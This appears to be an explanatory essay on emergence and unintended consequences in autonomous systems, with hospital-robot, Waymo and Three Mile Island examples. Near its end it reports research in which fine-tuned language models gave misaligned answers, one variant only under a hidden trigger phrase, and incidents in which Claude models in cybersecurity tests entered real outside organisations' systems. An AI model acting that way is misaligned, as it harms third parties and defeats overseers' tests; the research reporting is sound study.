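# Minimising emergent properties and unintended consequences in autonomous technologies

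## Autonomous systems and the standards that govern them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes and carries out decisions toward a goal without full, direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, survey drones, some weapons and AI agents (programs that work through tasks on a computer with little supervision). Designers of these systems are expected to minimise unspecified behaviour and unintended harm under engineering standards, military policy and law, though the wording varies. An *emergent property* is a property of a whole system that no part has alone. It arises from interactions among the parts or between the system and its surroundings. An *unintended consequence* is an effect of building or using a system that its designers or operators did not aim for, whether or not they foresaw it.

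### What makes a system autonomous

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, takes the definition above from an earlier survey. The words "full, direct" matter because control comes in degrees. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a mobile robot, which has no autonomy under complete remote control. It becomes semi-autonomous when a built-in unit picks its moves, and it may plan its own path while a remote operator still sets the destination. The paper also distinguishes the level of autonomy from its scope. A robot vacuum cleaner that schedules its cleaning around the household has a wider scope than one that only crosses a room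 and avoids obstacles. Designers often keep the scope narrow so that the machine can do its few tasks without help.

Here, "decide" has the technical meaning given in the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is to select a course of action or choose how to implement one. It does not imply thought or intention.

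Automation that follows fixed rules is the concept closest to autonomy, and the boundary between them is blurry. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an automatic system as doing exactly what its programmers laid down, and an autonomous one as able to make choices. This distinction is too sharp if taken literally, because an autonomous system also runs a program. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* acknowledges that all software makes decisions in a sense, since it takes one branch of its code over another. It calls a system autonomous if it makes decisions that a person might otherwise have made using intelligence and an understanding of the situation. A kettle that switches itself off at the boil is therefore automatic, while a car that stops at a red light, or classifies a shape ahead as a person rather than a lamp-post, is autonomous.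 By this definition, the term "autonomous" should fit where the environment is open, there are very many options, and the system has to act under considerable uncertainty.

A definition quoted in *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) distinguishes automatic from autonomous systems by how they handle goals. An automatic system can follow a path that someone else has set and correct for small disturbances along it, but it cannot choose a goal or work out a path to one. A thermostat is an automatic system. One could credit it with the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, as Fisher and colleagues remark, but its behaviour is too simple for that description to be useful.

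Autonomy is the delegation of a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one means of doing that task. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle that might use machine learning to interpret its camera images and hand-written rules to plan its route. A vehicle without any machine learning could still qualify as autonomous. Conversely, a program that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor uses AI but only advises. The Department excludes such decision aids from the guidebook's scope because they do not physically act.

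Engineers classify the arrangements between advice and full independence by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, the machine recommends and a person approves or rejects. With a human *on the loop*, a person monitors a system, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, and can shut it down. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody oversees the decision. One system may move through all of these within hours. The Department's vehicle drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when its sensors detect a construction crew, and signals a control room so that a remote operator can steer it through the single open lane.

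### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A driverless delivery van illustrates the other terms. The van is a *system*, a group of interacting elements that form a whole. Its front camera is a *component*, one of those elements. Its *environment* is whatever surrounds it and can affect it, such as the road surface, the rain and the cyclist in the next lane. A *learned component* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the image classifier that labels pedestrians. Engineers show the classifier many examples instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, and it then has to label people who were not in those examples. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that the objectives of such a component are therefore never directly defined.

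The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, covering geography, weather, time of day and traffic. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes the term from SAE J3016, the motor industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation. Standardland's *ODD*, an online glossary entry, includes the example of a vehicle meant only for a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under the University of York's guidance, the vehicle must also detect when the conditions of its domain no longer hold, and then either hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

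*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), is the common reference for harm and its causes. *Harm* is injury or damage to health, property or the environment, such as a cyclist's broken arm. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a two-tonne van moving among cyclists. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which in this example means how likely the van is to hit a cyclist and how badly it would hurt them.

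Defining risk as probability and severity "combined" does not specify how to combine them. The York definitions make risk the product of the two. Suppose an autonomous van scrapes a bumper once in a hundred trips, at a severity of 1, and kills someone once in a million trips, at a severity of 10,000. Both products are 0.01, so the two risks count as equal, which many people would not accept.

According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm if it does.

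A *specification* states in writing what a system must do, may do and must not do. Suppose the van's specification tells it to stop for any object taller than 30 centimetres. *Verification* checks whether the van meets this specification. For example, testers put a 35-centimetre box in the road and see whether the van stops. *Validation* checks whether a van built to the specification meets people's needs and is safe in real use. A van that stops for every test box but drives over a dog shorter than 30 centimetres has passed verification and failed validation.

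### What the operator used to do

Avoiding harm has traditionally depended in large part on a person. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down in case a child is running after it, even though no car manual covers this situation. McDermid and colleagues say that people cope well with goals that nobody has fully defined, such as driving from York to London, because they "fill in" the details on the way. An autonomous system must take over those decisions without the understanding of context that people acquire as they grow up. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental safety challenge of autonomy, ahead of machine learning.

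How much it matters depends on the environment. London's Docklands Light Railway runs autonomously, and McDermid and colleagues count it among systems with good safety records. But barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so engineers removed most unusual situations in advance. They cannot do this on an open road or a shared factory floor. The regulators at the Manchester workshop discussed a smaller example of the problem, a robot that inspects railway lines for landslips. It may encounter trespassers, and Abeywickrama and colleagues record that human-operated systems can often manage them more effectively.

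According to the Department of Defense guidebook, systems that take physical action without human control, and sometimes without the user's understanding, shift safety responsibility "from the user to the designer, developer, and tester". The guidebook supports this with two observations. Operators spend years learning to avoid and mitigate the risks of their equipment, and someone now has to build that experience into the design. Operators also supply assumptions that nobody wrote down. A military concept of operations, the document that describes how forces will use a system, traditionally leaves out much that human readers can infer, but the designers and testers of an autonomous system need all of it made explicit.

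Showing that a system is safe means showing that it has no hazards, and the Department notes that this is far harder than showing that a hazard exists. A trained operator was an independent layer of protection against hazards that the proof had missed. Without the operator, there is one less chance to catch a design flaw before it hurts someone. Surprises therefore matter more in autonomous systems than in operated ones, even when they are no more frequent.

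Human operators are not always safe either. The Department acknowledges that accidents kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of its equipment every year, even with highly trained people at the controls, and the Manchester workshop's discussion of drones credited autonomy with reducing human error. An autonomous system may well cause less harm overall than the operated one it replaces. But its designer has to think of an unusual case, or some general way to cope with it, months or years before it happens, while a driver can think of it at the time.

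The shift in responsibility is also incomplete. Some of the old protection survives where a person remains on the loop, though the Department of Defense warns that it weakens when oversight is remote, nontechnical or time-lagged. The Department wants testers to try cases in which the design relies on a human who fails to step in. The responsibility that shifts is the engineering task of anticipating harm. Accountability for accidents is a separate matter, and the Department sees continuing uncertainty about it.

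### Who tells designers what to do

Once designers are responsible, what they are required to do matters a great deal. The documents addressed to designers are of several kinds, which are easy to confuse.

A *standard* sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes, is meant for repeated use, and is approved by a recognised body. The World Trade Organization's definition, reproduced in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), adds that compliance is "not mandatory". Committees of experts usually write standards. ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies. These national bodies may join any technical committee whose subject interests them, and they vote on drafts. A guide such as *Safety aspects* needs at least 75 per cent of the votes cast. The US International Trade Administration describes a voluntary code under which standards bodies also give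 interested parties 60 days to comment before a standard is adopted. Two standards were written with autonomy in mind. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that can cause harm even when nothing in them has broken, and IEEE 7009, from an association of engineers, covers fail-safe design.

The word "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, but only for those who claim to follow the standard. Any wider force must come from a law that refers to the standard, a customer who writes it into a contract, or a regulator who accepts it as evidence. Fisher and colleagues describe the regulatory route, in which an authority sets regulations, an independent body certifies that a system complies with them, and the certifiers turn to standards for guidance on how a manufacturer can prove compliance. They add that many existing standards are never used by any regulator, and that most of those in force in 2020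 contained little or nothing about autonomy. Four years later, McDermid and colleagues still found that the general frameworks for autonomous systems mostly lacked objective criteria for judging compliance, so a manufacturer could follow such a framework carefully without knowing whether it had done enough to comply.

*Guidance* is advice from a body with expertise or authority. For example, the Defense Department's test and evaluation office wrote its guidebook for testers and programme managers, and describes it as "not a directive". The guidebook's influence depends on whether those people find it useful and whether their superiors expect them to have read it.

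A *directive*, in the American military sense, is an order from the top of a department to the rest of it. The rules are in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), issued under the secondary title that the Defense Department took in 2025. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, contains no procedures, and normally carries the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Below it stand instructions, which senior officials sign for their own areas and which may include general procedures, and manuals, which give the detailed steps. All of these bind the department's own components. Direction to the public has to go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of binding rules made by US federal agencies. So DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, commands the officials who develop and buy weapons, and reaches a manufacturer chiefly through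 what those officials demand in a contract. (In European Union law "directive" means something else: legislation that obliges member states to reach a stated result through laws of their own.)

A *law* comes from a legislature, or from an agency that a legislature has authorised to make regulations. It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts and regulators can enforce it with penalties. But legislators tend to write in general terms and leave much of the technical detail that designers need to standards.

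So many organisations write these standards that the aim of limiting surprises has no settled wording. A 2023 US State Department declaration on military AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by the time of the guidebook, calls for the ability to "avoid unintended consequences" and to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. Directive 3000.09 aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. ISO/IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A van that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag is doing something nobody intended, but it may have had no failure and may pose a risk that most people would tolerate.

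## What an emergent property is

Engineers often call the surprises they want to limit "emergent", a word they use in at least three senses. It can mean a property that the parts produce together but none of them has alone, a property that nobody could easily have predicted from the parts, or a property missing from the specification and the tests. These senses overlap so often that many documents do not distinguish them. For example, *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes emergent properties as ones that "cannot be attributed to any single element" and that the designers may not have expected. The phrase "may not" leaves it unclear whether surprise is part of the definition.

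### Two robots in a corridor

An example helps to separate the senses of "emergent property". An imaginary hospital buys two delivery robots to carry medicines and linen. Each robot is 60 centimetres wide and drives down the middle of a corridor 2.2 metres wide. Each has one safety rule, which is to stop when anything able to move, such as a person, a bed or another robot, is within two metres. The rule applies even to things that are standing still, because a person standing still may step sideways at any moment.

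In tests of the rule, a robot stops when a nurse walks towards it and drives on once the nurse has walked past and is more than two metres away. Testers repeat this with beds and wheelchairs, and both robots pass every time.

One night the robots meet head-on, and each stops two metres from the other. Each will move again only when the other has gone, so both stand there until somebody intervenes. They leave 80 centimetres of free floor on either side, so a porter who arrives with a metre-wide bed cannot get past.

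Nothing has broken, and both robots meet their specification the whole time. The tests missed the fact that the rule works only if the other party does not follow it too. A nurse walks on, but a second robot waits. Computer scientists call this a *deadlock* and know it well from programs that each hold something the other needs. (The wording of the rule matters. If "moving" meant in motion at that instant, each robot would detect that the other had stopped, start up, detect that the other had started too, and stop again. The bed would still be stuck.)

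### Interaction, surprise and specification

The interaction definition requires only that the parts produce the property together. The deadlock is emergent under this definition, even after the designer has drawn the whole sequence on a whiteboard, because a robot alone in the corridor never gets stuck in this way.

The interaction definition excludes properties that are only sums of the parts. Two 60-kilogram robots weigh 120 kilograms together, but no interaction between them produces that weight. The definition is still very broad, and includes even a van's ability to drive, because no wheel or battery can drive by itself. So it helps a designer find where a behaviour comes from, but not decide whether the behaviour is a problem.

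The surprise definition has stricter and looser forms. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict one, in which emergent behaviours are unpredictable even from knowledge of the parts and their interactions. The deadlock does not count as emergent under this definition, because anyone who knows the rule and thinks of two robots meeting can predict it.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, use a looser test with three conditions. A designer describes the local interactions in one language. An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in another. The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer, who is therefore surprised. In the hospital example, the two descriptions are "stop within two metres" and "the corridor is blocked". Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and Sipper give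 weight to how long the surprise lasts. The deadlock may puzzle the designer for a minute when the porter rings, so it is barely emergent that night and no longer emergent by morning.

Some emergent behaviour stays surprising for much longer. Ronald and Sipper compare a mail cart that follows a painted line with a litter-collecting robot whose behaviour an engineer has produced by artificial evolution, which generates many variants of a control program and keeps the best. The engineer can explain the cart with geometry. In their imagined demonstration, the litter robot clears 72 per cent of the rubbish it finds, but its designer cannot fully explain how its sensors and motors achieve this. Ronald and Sipper want a stringent review of testing before a company sells such a product. That seems right, since nobody has a theory that would show where the robot stops working.

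But surprise depends on what the observer knows. A programmer who had studied deadlocks might have spotted the corridor problem in the specification, while the hospital's manager might find it baffling for weeks. Rushby accepts this consequence in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides on failures in complex systems, arguing that qualities are emergent until people learn to explain them, and then become *resultant*, meaning straightforward consequences of the parts.

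The specification definition does not depend on the observer's state of mind. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022), a paper on machines that combine software with physical parts, credits the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and two colleagues with defining emergent properties as those "not in the original test specifications". The preprint *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) is less exact. It discusses emergent properties and unexpected behaviours that nobody mentioned during development, and proposes tools to detect behaviour that the specification and tests do not require, forbid or allow.

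The deadlock is emergent in this sense too, because neither robot's specification mentions meeting another robot. It stays emergent until someone amends the documents, even if the designer already understands it. If the designer adds the requirement "two robots shall not block each other" and a test for it, the deadlock stops being emergent, even if the robots keep failing the test. The definition is also too broad, because it would make a squeaking wheel emergent if the specification omitted squeaks, even though the wheel squeaks by itself.

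| Definition | When the robots first deadlock | Once the designer understands it | Once it is in the specification and tests, with the robots unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Emergent | Emergent | Emergent |
| Surprise | Emergent to most observers | Not emergent | Not emergent |
| Specification | Emergent | Emergent | Not emergent |

The interaction definition of "emergent" is the best one to use, because whether a property meets it depends only on the robots and their surroundings. Surprise and omission still matter, but "unexpected" and "unspecified" describe them well enough.

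Omissions from a specification are particularly important when every component works. Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified all its parts. One is an unanticipated requirement. The engineers prove that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it lacks S, which nobody thought to require. In the hospital, S is "a bed can always get through", which is easy to miss because nothing in a robot's control software refers to corridors being passable.

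The other is an unanticipated interaction. Rushby writes it with ∥ for "running together with" and ⊢ for "guarantees":

A∥B ⊢ P and A∥C ⊢ Q, but A∥B∥C ⊬ P

Suppose A is a delivery robot, B a lift and C a floor-cleaning machine. Engineers check that the robot always gets out of the lift (P) and that it never hits the cleaning machine (Q). Then someone parks the cleaning machine outside the lift door. The robot detects an object within two metres and stays in the lift. P fails even though all three machines behave correctly.

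### Weak and strong emergence

Rushby suspects that all such failures result from ignorance of the requirements, the components or their interactions. If so, enough knowledge would prevent them. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of everything called emergent.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. It is *weakly emergent* if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles governing the lower level. His candidate for strong emergence is consciousness.

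The philosopher Mark Bedau defines weak emergence differently. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a state of the whole weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules of the parts, but only by simulation, which means working through what happens step by step. The corridor deadlock may be weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, since it was unexpected, but it is not in Bedau's, because one can predict it from a short argument about who waits for whom. A whole day in which forty robots share lifts and corridors with beds and visitors comes closer to Bedau's idea, because the hospital would probably have to simulate the day to find out whether one ward will get its lunch late.

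The paper *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends a version of Bedau's account but reports the objection that weak emergence concerns only what people can know, not how the world is. It also quotes Joshua Epstein's complaint that the account tries to preserve a "mystery gap" between the large scale and the small. The objection matters less in engineering, because a designer needs to know whether a calculation will settle a question or only a simulation will. Unlike surprise, the answer does not depend on the designer's mood or experience.

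Engineers therefore need the concept of weak emergence, preferably as Bedau defines it. Neither analysis nor simulation could predict strongly emergent behaviour, because no amount of information about the parts would yield the behaviour of the whole. Nobody has needed strong emergence to explain a robot or a car. Weakly emergent behaviour can appear in a simulation, but only if the simulation contains the right parts. The deadlock, for example, would never have appeared in a simulation with only one robot, even with a hundred nurses.

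Engineers do not always use these terms as philosophers do. SEBoK's *Emergence*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, uses "strong emergence" for behaviour that designers did not anticipate, such as the cascading shutdown in the US-Canada blackout of 2003. Chalmers would call that weak emergence. The entry also makes a more useful distinction, between properties that engineers could have predicted but did not consider and properties that are truly unpredictable. The corridor deadlock was predictable, so a better review might have caught it.

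### Expected or unexpected, useful or harmful

Defining emergence by interaction lets a designer ask separately whether anyone expected an emergent behaviour and whether it helps or harms.

| | Useful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Drones in a swarm spread out to cover a field | Dense traffic forms a jam without any accident |
| **Unexpected** | A vehicle repeats its path so exactly that other machines can rely on it | Driverless taxis honk at one another in a car park at night |

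Swarm coverage is an emergent property that designers want. Each drone may follow a rule as simple as "move away from your nearest neighbour", and none holds a plan of the whole field. The designers chose the rule because drones that follow it cover the field together.

Traffic jams are harmful, and road engineers still cannot prevent many of them, although they now know why jams happen. In heavy traffic a fast car cannot overtake a slow one and has to brake, which makes the car behind brake too. Rushby notes that adding this rule to a model of individual cars explains jams, and that more sophisticated models predict "phantom" jams, which form without an obstruction.

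Harel and colleagues imagine an autonomous factory vehicle or golf cart that repeats the same path with unusual precision. Its designers could use this predictability elsewhere in the system, but the behaviour is also harmful because the wheels wear a track in the floor or grass. The designers might randomise the paths to prevent the damage, but they would then lose the predictability.

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis honked at each other in a rented lot beside apartment buildings in San Francisco, where the company parked them between trips. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* says the honking began on 28 July. Neighbours told a resident, Randol White, that "peak honk" came at about four in the morning, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. Another resident said in ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco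 residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) that the noise had caused more wake-ups in two weeks than there had been in the previous 20 years combined.

The cause was a new safety feature that, to prevent low-speed collisions, made a Waymo car honk if another car came too close while reversing towards it. On a city street this warns a careless human driver, but in a lot with more than two dozen Waymo cars, the reversing car was often another Waymo. The company told CBS News that the feature had worked well in the city but that "we didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

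The noise did not stop as soon as the cause was known. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that a neighbour's livestream recorded more honking at 4 a.m. after a first fix. A Waymo director then joined the stream and said that the company had never intended the cars to honk at each other while idling in the lot, and that all of them had now been updated. NewsNation reported at least two software updates.

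The honking closely resembles the hospital corridor case. In both, designers wrote a sensible rule for encounters with people, and the machines then encountered other machines following the same rule. Each car honked as programmed, but nobody had planned for the cars to honk together every night. Once the cause was explained, the honking became expected behaviour that Waymo's engineers could work on.

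### Safety as an emergent property

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property. In Leveson's example, an engineer can examine a valve in an industrial plant and establish that it is reliable, meaning that it opens and closes when it should. But nobody can tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe. The plant's safety depends on what flows through the valve, what happens when it opens, and what the operators know about it.

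The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved such a valve. As Hugues and Cancila describe it, a relief valve received the command to close but stayed open. The control-room display showed only that the system had sent the command, not whether the valve had closed. Maintenance workers had also left another valve closed that should have been open. The operators relied on the display and made the wrong choices. A better relief valve would have helped, but even perfect valves would not have corrected the display, which worked as designed.

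For a driverless car the equivalent of the plant's safety is the absence of collisions. Rushby points out that "collision" has no meaning for the brakes, the steering or the accelerator, which only slow, turn or speed up the car. Rushby reports a proposal by Black and Koopman for connecting the two levels. They would give each component a local goal, such that all the local goals together are equivalent to the safety goal of the whole. Because of emergence, something may be missing from the list, so they add an unknown term X:

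safety goal = goal 1 and goal 2 and ... and goal n and X

The engineers then try to make X as small as possible. Rushby thinks this takes too simple a view of how goals combine when components interact. In the hospital example, each robot's local goal is to stop near moving objects. The goal of keeping the corridor clear belongs in X, but stating it does not help while both local goals stand, because the robots block the corridor by meeting them. The designer has to change the local goals, for example by having one robot back away.

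If Leveson is right, inspectors cannot certify a system part by part. Rushby gives this kind of hidden interaction as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines. In their 2021 framework, McDermid and colleagues similarly distinguish component accidents from systemic ones. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, they attribute the accident to a component. They view the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as systemic, because the unsafe behaviour was an emergent property of a system that included the pilots. They write that knowing the parts and their individual failures might not have been enough to predict this behaviour, but that a simulation with pilots could have revealed it.

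Leveson's claim that safety is emergent holds only under the interaction definition. Safety would not count as emergent under the other two, because "do not collide" is an obvious requirement to put in a driverless car's specification, and few people are surprised when a car arrives safely. If safety is emergent, it is doubtful that designers should try to minimise emergence as such.

### Emergence inside one trained model

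Engineers design robots, lifts and valves separately and can test each one alone. A neural network, by contrast, is made of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. Training sets these weights, and nobody writes a specification for a single weight or tests it alone.

Ronald and Sipper nevertheless apply their surprise test to a network that recognises handwriting. They call its behaviour emergent because an observer may know every weight and still be unable to explain fully how the network classifies letters it was not trained on. They add that some handwriting recognisers developed surprising faults after reaching the market.

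*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent finding about language models. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that had a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

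A comparison model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code after the researchers changed the requests to say that it was for a computer security class. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment, and the lack of an innocent reason for it seems to have mattered. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. Its misaligned answers also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the misalignment.

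Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with different training material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a mechanism and found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. They could increase or reduce the misalignment by strengthening or weakening this pattern. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

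"Emergent" has a slightly different meaning here than in the hospital example. The finding fits the surprise definition because experts surveyed before publication had not expected it, although later work on the mechanisms has begun to explain it. It also fits the specification definition, because the training examples contained insecure code and nothing about enslaving anyone. It fits the interaction definition poorly, because no separately designed components interacted. Counting interactions between the model's weights would make everything the model does emergent.

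The difference affects testing. A tester can expose the deadlock just by putting a second robot in the corridor. To expose emergent misalignment, a tester has to question the model about subjects far removed from its new training, with no list of components to suggest which subjects to try.

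## What an unintended consequence is

Emergence depends on how a system works, but whether a consequence is unintended depends on what somebody was trying to achieve. The same event can therefore be unintended by the designer and wanted by the user. Many people also use "unintended" to mean "unforeseen", but someone can foresee a consequence without intending it.

### Merton's five causes

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which the encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* describes as one of the first systematic analyses of the subject. Merton was mainly interested in organised action, because organisations usually state their purposes and procedures. Engineers do the same when they write a specification, so Merton's list of causes applies well to engineering too.

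*Ignorance* is the most obvious cause. A hospital cannot know exactly how visitors will behave around delivery robots until the robots are in use. Merton thought such ignorance was often reasonable, because people have limited time and energy and must act before they know everything. *Error* includes assuming that what worked before will work again. A manufacturer might reuse a braking rule that worked for years in a warehouse and find that it fails on a ward, where patients shuffle and stop without warning.

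People sometimes want a result so badly that they do not consider what else will follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A manager who has promised working robots by Monday, for example, may skip the trial on the wards. *Basic values* can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever happens. Merton's example, which draws on Max Weber, is the Protestant who works hard and spends little out of religious duty, and so grows rich, which undermines the austere life that the duty demanded.

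Finally, a public prediction can turn out false because people react to it. If a carmaker announces that its driverless cars always stop for pedestrians, more pedestrians may step out in front of them, some too late for any car to stop.

Research and testing reduce ignorance and error, but they help much less when a manager with a Monday deadline could have found out what would happen and chose not to.

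### Unintended, unanticipated and unforeseeable

Merton's 1936 paper was about "unanticipated" consequences. In his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing, and most social scientists followed. Treating the two words as synonyms hides a common kind of effect, one that people foresee and do not want but accept anyway. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows about its side effects and weighs them against the benefit, but does not intend them.

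Governments sometimes foresee the unintended consequences of their policies. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that Chinese officials had anticipated that the one-child policy would lead to a shortage of girls, went ahead, and kept the subject out of public debate. Many writers call the shortage an unintended consequence, as if it had surprised those officials. The term is accurate, but readers who take "unintended" to mean "unexpected" will mistake a decision for an accident.

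Engineers therefore need two more terms alongside *unintended*. An effect is *unanticipated* if the people who built or used the system did not think of it beforehand, and *unforeseeable* if they could not have thought of it with the knowledge and reasonable effort available at the time. Every unforeseeable effect is unanticipated and every unanticipated effect is unintended, but neither statement works in reverse. The imaginary hospital with the two delivery robots could meet all the combinations:

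| Effect of the robots | Unintended | Unanticipated | Unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linen reaches the wards | No | No | No |
| The motors wake light sleepers, as noise tests had suggested they would | Yes | No | No |
| Two robots meet and block a corridor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hearing aid invented years later buzzes whenever a robot passes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hearing aid is a less certain case than it appears in the table. Nobody could have foreseen that particular device, but any radio engineer could have foreseen that some future device would pick up interference. Whether an effect is foreseeable therefore depends on how precisely one describes it, which complicates laws that hold designers responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen. Designers can also anticipate an effect only in part. When Waymo's taxis honked at each other all night, the company said it had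 not quite anticipated how often this would happen.

These differences affect what a designer should do. Somebody has to decide whether the motor noise is worth it and take responsibility for that decision. The corridor problem calls for a more careful review. For the hearing aid problem, the hospital can only limit radio emissions in general and listen to complaints.

Ethicists have long disputed whether a lack of intention excuses a harm that somebody foresaw. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a person may knowingly cause harm if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is neither the aim nor the means of achieving it, and the reason for acting is serious enough. Sceptics doubt that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm matters so much, since the patients whom the robots wake are equally tired in both cases.

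### Whose intention counts

Suppose the hospital's owners buy the robots to employ fewer porters. The designers only wanted the robots to move linen, though they could guess what their customers would do. The nurses who operate the robots wanted help, and the patients lose the porter they used to chat with. The owners intended the job losses but the other groups did not, so calling the losses "an unintended consequence of the robots" is unclear without specifying who didn't intend them.

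A consequence is usually called unintended if the system's designers and operators did not intend it, because they decide what the system does. US military policy, for example, defines an "unintended engagement" by what commanders and operators meant to target. The intentions of an owner who sets the system's purpose and instructs its operators should also count. Otherwise, a hospital could plan job cuts and then describe them as a side effect of the machine.

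Patients and passers-by have no goals for the robot that it could fail to meet, but it can still hurt them. Their injuries count whatever the designer intended. A toy company may intend children to play with its robot for hours, and the children may be worse off for it.

An essay from Santa Clara University on the unanticipated consequences of technology argues that the designer of a new system is usually not the best judge of the good or harm it will do, yet is often the person others have to ask. That is a good reason to ask the patients and porters as well.

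### Four kinds of cause

Merton's causes are about people's decisions. Engineers also want to know what went wrong in the world. A driverless delivery van, for example, can cause unintended harm in at least four ways.

The van may *malfunction*. For example, a connector corrodes, the camera loses its picture and the van fails to brake. Nobody intends this, but engineers generally anticipate it because they know that connectors corrode.

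An autonomous system may function correctly in the wrong situation. For example, a self-driving van may stop for a pedestrian, as it should, while its back half is still on a railway crossing. A separate group of safety standards covers hazards like this, where nothing has broken.

People may *misuse* the van. For example, thieves might discover that they can stop it by standing in front of it, and use this to steal parcels. The designer did not intend the theft, even though the thieves did. Misuse need not be malicious, since a tired customer might sit on the van's loading step.

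The van may also have *wider social effects*. Cheap delivery could put more vans on the road and put corner shops out of business. Testing a single van would not reveal these effects, because each van may work perfectly and there may be no accident to investigate.

The kinds of unintended consequence overlap. The thieves are exploiting a function that works correctly, and a fix that makes the van less likely to stop would create a much worse hazard.

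### Unintended without emergence, and the reverse

A single coding error can have unintended effects without any emergence. Suppose a programmer mistakenly sets the lock on a robot's medicine drawer to close after 300 seconds instead of 30, leaving the drawer open for five minutes. The lock would do the same if tested on its own on a workbench, so the fault is in the lock and does not come from an interaction.

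A drone display is the opposite case, as is the swarm that spreads out to cover a field. Each drone keeps five metres from its two neighbours and fifty metres from a central point. The ring they form together is emergent, but it is also the intended result.

The blocked corridor is both emergent and unintended. A designer who looks only for surprising interactions will miss unintended consequences such as the drawer. Trying to remove all emergence would also remove useful behaviour such as the ring.

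### The tests that reached the real internet

Incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, are even harder to fit into these definitions. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others of similar severity.

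In each test, the model had to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration that Anthropic traced to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had left off the safeguards against hacking it puts on released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

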